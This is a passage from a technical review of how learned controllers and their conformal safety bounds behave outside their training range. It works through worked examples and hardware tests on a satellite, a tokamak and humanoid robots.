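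Separate deadlines for different types of fault would help if, say, reversed actuators took longer to recover from than weak ones. The shield would need a way to identify the type of fault. If it relied on the adaptation module, the module could assign an unfamiliar fault the code of a familiar one, and the shield would apply the wrong deadline. Weighting the calibration runs could account for a different mix of known faults in flight, but not for a fault outside the envelope.

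*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) deals more directly with the danger during the wait. It defines a recovery set, a group of safe states in which a backup policy can keep the machine even without its learned vision system. The normal controller may only follow plans that keep this set within reach. A detector for unfamiliar conditions triggers the fallback, and conformal calibration sets the detector's threshold. The same idea could be applied to a deadline by ending the wait early whenever further delay would put the recovery set out of reach. However, the backup policy must still work after the fault, which isn't guaranteed for an actuator fault.

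The shield can also adapt. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Safety through Adaptive Shielding*, infer hidden parameters such as friction or mass distribution during operation and use them in both the policy and the shield. The shield forecasts risks such as coming too close to an obstacle and uses conformal prediction to allow for uncertainty. This should help when these parameters change within a familiar range. Outside that range, the shield and the policy may both rely on the same wrong estimate, so the shield is a less independent check than it seems.

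### Adjusting the bound during operation

Another approach drops the fixed bound. Adaptive conformal inference, introduced by Gibbs and Candès in 2021, uses feedback from recent errors to correct its coverage. In a simple version, the bound $q_t$ rises after a score exceeds it and falls slightly otherwise:

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(m_t - \alpha).$$

Here $m_t$ is 1 if the score at step $t$ exceeded the bound and 0 if it did not, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. Adding up $T$ steps gives

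$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t = \alpha + \frac{q_{T+1} - q_1}{\eta\,T}.$$

If the scores have an upper limit, the bound cannot drift indefinitely, so the last term shrinks towards zero and the long-run share of misses approaches $\alpha$. This argument does not require exchangeability, but the scores must stay bounded and the true result must become known after each prediction.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) uses this kind of feedback to decide when to switch from a task policy to one that is expected to be safer. The paper proves that the share of steps on which its bound on the next safety value holds approaches $1 - \alpha$ over time. The bound could still fail several times in a row at the worst moment. The paper states that the method does not certify the backup policy as safe and does not rule out individual unsafe steps, although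 the machine may still recover from them.

A cliff can violate the requirement that scores stay bounded. Suppose the score in the actuator example is the size of the error, both the error and the bound start at 1, and $\eta$ and $\alpha$ are both 0.1. Each miss raises the bound by 0.09. At $b = 2.3$, the error grows by 12% per step, or at least 0.12, so it exceeds the bound at every step. A larger $\eta$ lets the bound keep up for longer, but the error grows exponentially and eventually overtakes a bound that rises in fixed steps.

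Feedback can also arrive too late or not at all. A controller can measure its one-step prediction error almost immediately, but it can check a recovery deadline only once per fault. A spacecraft with a single unfamiliar fault would have no earlier results to use in adjusting its deadline. Dolgov points out that in pose estimation, a craft in orbit has no true poses to check its estimates against.

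### Giving more weight to nearby data

Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, extend a bound on model error to unfamiliar conditions by assuming that errors change gradually. They use the bound in model predictive control (MPC), which plans several steps ahead with a model, carries out the start of the plan and then plans again. The planner needs the bound because their model is a neural network. A second network estimates the size and shape of the error in each situation, and conformal calibration scales that estimate.

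For a planned state and command, calibration case $i$ receives the weight

$$w_i = \rho^{\,d_i}, \qquad 0 < \rho \le 1,$$

where $d_i$ is the distance between the planned state and command and those in the calibration case. The planned case has a weight of 1, which goes to an infinite score as in weighted conformal prediction. With $\tilde w_i$ as each case's share of the total weight, the method guarantees coverage of at least

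$$1 - \alpha - \sum_i \tilde w_i\, d_{\mathrm{TV}}(i),$$

where $d_{\mathrm{TV}}(i)$ is a total variation distance that measures how much swapping the new score with the $i$-th calibration score would change their joint distribution. Unlike the weights for a known change in the mix of cases, these do not require a density ratio, so they remain defined outside the data. The price is the last term, which nobody can calculate without knowing the errors in the new conditions.

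Suppose such a bound uses 99 calibration cases, all at the same distance $d$ from the planned case, with $\rho = 0.5$. As $d$ increases from zero, the 90% bound rises from the 90th smallest score to the largest. Beyond $d = 3.46$, the infinite score has more than a tenth of the weight and the bound becomes infinite. With $\rho = 0.9$, this happens at about $d = 22.8$. The designer's choice of $\rho$ therefore determines where the bound stops being finite, but the machine may behave unpredictably much sooner. While the bound is finite, the calibrated score can't exceed the largest calibration score. Only the second network can raise the bound on the actual error further, and its estimates outside the data are also extrapolations.

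The planner uses the bound to compute a tube around its intended path that should contain the actual path, and keeps the whole tube away from obstacles. The tube should widen in unfamiliar regions, and the planner can search for a route with smaller errors. In simulations of a car and a quadcopter, Srinivasan and colleagues report better safety and more accurate predictions than with fixed-bound and non-robust planners, especially outside the data.

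The guarantee for a whole plan adds up the chances of failure at every step, so 90% coverage over ten steps allows an average failure chance of only 1% per step. That 1% has to include twice the distance term above, plus an allowance for the machine being elsewhere in the tube. The theorem also assumes that the states and commands are independent of the calibration data, which is hard to satisfy when the planner chooses its path using a bound computed from those data. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues identified the same circularity in using an old bound as a new controller's safety margin.

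The distance compares states and commands, not physical parameters, so "outside" has a narrower meaning here than for a spacecraft fault. A car going faster than in any calibration run is far from the data, but a car with a heavier load can have the same state and command as a calibration case. The distance is then zero, and the method gives that case full weight even though the load has changed the error. To extend the method to physical parameters, an engineer would have to include them in the distance, which requires knowing or estimating them. Srinivasan and colleagues also update the bounds with data collected during operation, which could reveal the effect of a new load after the machine starts moving.

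Performance can collapse abruptly even when the assumption of gradual change holds. In the actuator example, a model fitted at $b = 1$ has a one-step error proportional to $b - 1$. This error changes smoothly through the stability limit at $b = 2.17$, where the recovery time becomes infinite. It is therefore safer to bound one-step errors and work out their combined effect than to assume that recovery times change gradually. A reversed actuator is different because $b$ jumps from 1 to −1 without passing through the values between, and nearby calibration cases give no warning of the change.

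### Allowing for a stated amount of shift

An engineer can also decide in advance how much the scores may change and enlarge the bound to match. Exchangeability gives way to a limit on the shift, which can take several forms:

| Assumed limit on the shift | Adjustment for 90% coverage | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The share of scores below any threshold changes by at most $\varepsilon$ | Calibrate at $90\% + \varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon = 5\%$ requires a 95% bound |
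| No set of scores becomes more than $\Gamma$ times as likely | Calibrate at an error rate of $10\%/\Gamma$ | $\Gamma = 5$ requires a 98% bound |
| Every score grows by at most a factor $c$ | Multiply the 90% bound by $c$ | $c = 1.5$ turns four steps into six |

The first two limits compare probabilities, and even a mild extrapolation failure can exceed them. At $b = 1.7$, recovery always takes six steps, which never happens inside the envelope. The share of runs that recover within five steps therefore falls from 100% to zero, and no finite $\Gamma$ is large enough. The third limit covers this case because recovery takes only 1.5 times as long as the original bound. It fails at the cliff, beyond which no finite factor is enough.

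The guarantee is only as reliable as the stated limit, and Dolgov's results show that choosing one would be hard. With the same network and sunlamp photographs, the orientation bound needed to grow about fivefold and the position bound more than thirteenfold. Tests outside the envelope can suggest a limit, but their results apply only to the conditions tested.

Imprecise inference takes a similar approach but uses a set of possible distributions instead of one. The bound has to hold under every distribution in the set, so the method assumes that the true distribution is in the set instead of assuming exchangeability with the original data. If held-out cases determine the size of the set, the method also needs an assumption about how those cases relate to future ones. When the set includes conditions past a cliff, the bound can be valid but too large to be useful. For the illustrative actuator,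 a set that includes every strength from 0.5 to 2.1 gives a recovery bound of 48 steps. If the set extends to 2.2, the only valid bound is infinite. If it stops at 2.1 but the real strength is 2.2, the 48-step bound fails.

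## What tests on real hardware add

In a simulator, the experimenter sets every parameter, so they know whether a test lies outside the training range. On a real machine, they have to infer this from measurements, which is often impossible. Results from a satellite, a fusion experiment and two humanoid robots show how much we can learn about extrapolation from a successful hardware test.

### A satellite controller trained in simulation

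InnoCube is a 4.2 kg satellite, built by two German universities and launched in January 2025. On 30 October 2025, a neural network turned it to a commanded orientation. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the first success of its kind in orbit. Once a second, the network reads the orientation error, the rotation rates, the wheel speeds and the magnetic field, and outputs a torque for each of three reaction wheels. The team trained it entirely in Basilisk, the simulator Shojaei used to model spacecraft faults.

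Training produced two versions of the controller. The second started from the first and trained for another billion steps, with wider training ranges, a changed reward and the operators' new safety limits. The table compares the training conditions with those in orbit.

| Condition | In training | In orbit | Inside the envelope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moments of inertia | ±15% per axis | Estimate within 2.5% of the design value | Almost certainly |
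| Uncancelled magnetism | Up to 25% (second version) | About 24% on one axis | Probably, but barely |
| Rotation at the start of a turn | Up to 5° per second per axis (second version) | 6.2° per second in one test | No, slightly outside |
| Limit on wheel torque | 336 rpm per second (first version) | 50 rpm per second | No, never varied |
| Delay before a wheel responds | None | Up to about 20 seconds | No, never varied |
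| False jumps in measured wheel speed | None | More than 150 rpm | No, never varied |

The second row shows how uncertain such a judgement can be. InnoCube was unexpectedly magnetic, and it uses coils to cancel the effect. One axis needs 0.459 A·m² of cancellation, and the single set of coils in use supplies about 0.35, which leaves 24% of the effect uncancelled. But the coils' measured strengths ranged from 0.31 to 0.39, so the remainder could be from 15% to 32%.

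The torque limit is the clearest test outside the training range because the operators chose its value. The first version of the controller had trained with almost seven times as much torque, yet it completed a turn of about 149° and settled within 1° of the target on every axis after 114 seconds. However, a torque limit is a mild change. It slows large turns without affecting the small commands used near the target, whereas a weak or reversed actuator would affect every command.

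The second version flew 13 turns in two main sessions in December 2025 and settled within 1° on all of them. The turns took 75 seconds on average, compared with about 40 in simulations of the same turns. For one 120° turn, six simulated attempts took 36 to 38 seconds and six real ones took 44 to 96. The unmodelled effects therefore slowed the turns but reduced final accuracy little. In a separate test, one wheel twice stopped responding to commands for several seconds, much like a temporary fault with a gain of zero. The satellite could not hold its target meanwhile, but it settled once the wheel responded again.

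InnoCube's ordinary PD controller settled within 1° on only five of the 13 turns in the same two lists, but within 2° on all of them. This comparison is a poor guide to which method is better, because engineers had tuned the PD controller for a mission that needed a pointing accuracy of only 17°. But the PD controller, which has no training envelope, never lost control with the same delayed and unreliable wheels. Simple feedback was apparently enough to cope with them, so the network's success is weak evidence that it can extrapolate to harder changes.

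### A new scenario in a fusion experiment

A tokamak confines a hot plasma with magnetic fields while an electric current flows through it. To end an experiment, operators ramp the current down and try to avoid a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma that can damage the machine. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022) showed that a controller trained in simulation under varied conditions could run on the TCV tokamak in Switzerland without fine-tuning there.

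Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025), in *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, instead learned a simulator of the ramp-down from past experiments. Its equation for the plasma's stored energy $W$ is

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = -\frac{W}{\tau_E} + I_p^2\,f_1 - nV f_2 + P.$$

Here $\tau_E$ is the time over which the plasma loses its energy, $I_p$ is the current, $n$ the density, $V$ the volume and $P$ the external heating. Neural networks supply $f_1$ and $f_2$, which describe heating by the current and losses by radiation. Another network corrects a standard formula for $\tau_E$ by at most 25% in either direction. This cap limits the damage from a bad correction outside the training data, although the formula itself can still be wrong.

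Reinforcement learning in this simulator then produced a schedule for the current, heating and plasma shape. The schedule depends only on time, so it is a plan rather than a controller that reacts to measurements. The plasma's starting state and many of the simulator's terms were randomised during the search so that the plan would tolerate errors in both.

For the extrapolation test, Wang and colleagues raised the current from 140 to 170 kiloamperes in a high-pressure plasma near its density limit. TCV had no ramp-down data for this scenario. They predicted ranges for the stored energy, the density and several measures of stability throughout the ramp-down before running the experiment, so they could not adjust the model to fit the result.

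The team made two attempts, and both ended below the target current of 40 kiloamperes. In the first, part of the heating failed and the plasma started with an instability that the model did not include. The measurements strayed further from the predictions, but the plasma did not disrupt. In the second, the measurements mostly stayed within the predicted ranges, and the energy and density predictions were accurate. The largest errors came from poor control of the plasma's shape, which also contributed to the plasma losing good confinement earlier than the model had predicted.

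The training data probably included currents of 170 kiloamperes, because the team fine-tuned the model on 44 experiments at 200 kiloamperes or less, after initial training on a wider set. The combination of that current with high pressure and density was new, as with the Martian catapult under Venusian gravity. The search for a plan also sampled starting currents around 170 kiloamperes, so the plan stayed within the range it was designed for and only the learned simulator had to extrapolate.

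Even a modest step can be dangerous in a tokamak. At JET, a larger machine in Britain, increasing the current by about 15% raised the share of experiments that ended in a disruption from roughly 20% to 50%. If the risk at TCV had also been 50%, there would still have been a one in four chance of two attempts without a disruption.

An earlier ramp-down at TCV failed because of a kind of error that training had left out. The gap between the plasma and the inner wall was slightly off, which made the plasma much less stable, and it disrupted. The team then added random gap errors to the search. A later experiment had similar errors but stayed stable, probably because the new plan kept the plasma closer to the outer wall. The team had also retrained the simulator on new data between the two experiments, so the added randomisation may not explain the whole improvement.

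### Two minutes of data from the target

A third approach accepts that the real conditions may lie outside the training envelope and collects some data there. Xie, Sobanbabu and colleagues (2026), in *FADA*, divide a humanoid robot's policy into two networks. A planner $P$ takes the command $c_t$ and recent observations $h_t$ and predicts how the body should move over the next six steps. An inverse dynamics model $I$ takes that planned motion and the recent history of observations and actions, $k_t$, and outputs the action $a_t$ that should produce it:

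$$\hat y_t = P(h_t, c_t), \qquad a_t = I(k_t, \hat y_t).$$

Both networks first train in simulation with domain randomisation. The robot then runs for about two minutes in its new conditions, recording its actions and the motion $y_t$ that followed. Xie and colleagues freeze the planner and adjust the second network to reduce

$$\big\lVert I(k_t, y_t) - a_t \big\rVert^2.$$

The method needs no reward or expert demonstration, because even if the robot stumbles, the recording correctly pairs an action with the motion it produced. The method assumes that a new load or surface changes how the robot should carry out a motion but not which motion it should aim for.

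The team compared the adapted policy with two policies trained with only domain randomisation: the same networks before adaptation, and a standard adaptive policy similar to Rapid Motor Adaptation. The table shows four of the five hardware tasks, with five trials per policy on each task. Errors are relative to those of the standard adaptive policy.

| Task | Standard policy | FADA before adaptation | FADA after adaptation |
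|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a narrow ramp with 15° slopes | 0 of 5 succeed | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Pulling a 6 kg laundry basket | 0 of 5 succeed | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Kung fu movements on soft mats | Error 1.00 | 1.18 | 0.86 |
| Walking with 1 kg on one arm | Error 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.87 |

On the fifth task, carrying groceries between poles, the adapted policy's error was 20% lower than the standard policy's. The rise from one to four successes on the ramp could easily be luck, since chance would produce a difference that large about one time in five. Across the ramp and basket tasks combined, successes rose from two to nine in ten trials, which is much harder to explain by chance.

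It is less clear how far these tasks lay outside the training range. Xie and colleagues say the soft mats were outside it, and they do not assume that the other conditions were within their training ranges. The 1 kg load was lighter than the 6 kg maximum for that robot's torso in training, but it hung from one arm.

In a simulated test, the distance from the training range is known. Here the training payloads ran from −3 to 6 kg, where a negative value makes the robot lighter, and the test payloads ran from 0 to 30 kg. At 20 kg, the policy without target data completed 43% of the commanded steps before failing. After adapting to two minutes of data at that weight, it completed 94%, and its speed error was about half as large. At 30 kg, the robot fell too soon to collect enough useful data. Adaptation can therefore extend the range of payloads a policy can handle, but only if the robot stays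 upright long enough under the original policy to collect data outside that range.

Whether extra data from the target helps also depends on which part of the policy it updates. In other simulated tests, retraining the whole second network on two minutes of data raised the error by 10–29%, while training a small set of added weights lowered it by 12–15%. The benefit largely levelled off at about two minutes of data.

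Adaptation adds the target conditions to the training data, as selectively widening the training range does, so these gains do not show that a policy extrapolates. However, a policy adapted at 10 kg in the simulated payload test did extrapolate somewhat beyond the new data, keeping about 90% of the benefit at 15 kg.

### Why a success is hard to interpret

Most successes on hardware could mean either that the controller extrapolated or that the real conditions were inside its training range. To tell which, the team needs the real parameter values, but it often has to estimate them. The InnoCube satellite has no star tracker, and even its orientation errors are calculated by adding up gyroscope readings, so a slow drift in the gyroscope would not show up as a pointing error.

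The small number of trials adds more uncertainty. If all $n$ independent trials succeed, the lowest success rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence is

$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Successes without a failure | Lowest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 2, as in the TCV test | 22% |
| 5, as in FADA's basket task | 55% |
| 13, as in LeLaR's two main sessions | 79% |
| 59 | 95% |

The figure for LeLaR is optimistic because turns flown in the same session share wheels, temperature and calibration, so they are not fully independent. For TCV, Wang and colleagues warn that a tokamak's behaviour drifts over time, for example with the condition of its walls, so more attempts would cover more conditions rather than repeat one test.

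Operators also avoid the settings where a learned controller is most likely to fail suddenly. InnoCube's safety software would have switched off the controller if the satellite rotated faster than 20° per second on any axis, but it never had to. Operators also limited each unsupervised test to 15 minutes. These sensible precautions mean that the tests cover gentle conditions more thoroughly than dangerous ones. None of the three teams deliberately reversed an actuator.

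Published successes may also be unrepresentative of all attempts. Djebko and colleagues mention an earlier project that planned to fly a learned controller on the European satellite OPS-SAT but ended up testing full control only in simulation and on the ground. Other attempts may have failed and never been published. If ten teams each tried an extrapolation with a 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 89%.

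None of the three studies compared controllers trained on different amounts of simulated data from a fixed parameter range, so they do not test Shojaei's claim that more data does harm. InnoCube's second controller had more training than the first, but its ranges, reward and safety limits changed too.

A more direct hardware test could imitate a faulty actuator by using software to multiply each command by a chosen gain before it reaches a healthy motor. The software could restore the normal gain if the machine approached a safety limit. Engineers could then compare controllers trained on different amounts of data at the same gains, inside and outside the training range. This would reproduce weak or reversed actuators fairly well, but not delays, wear or changes in the machine's mass.
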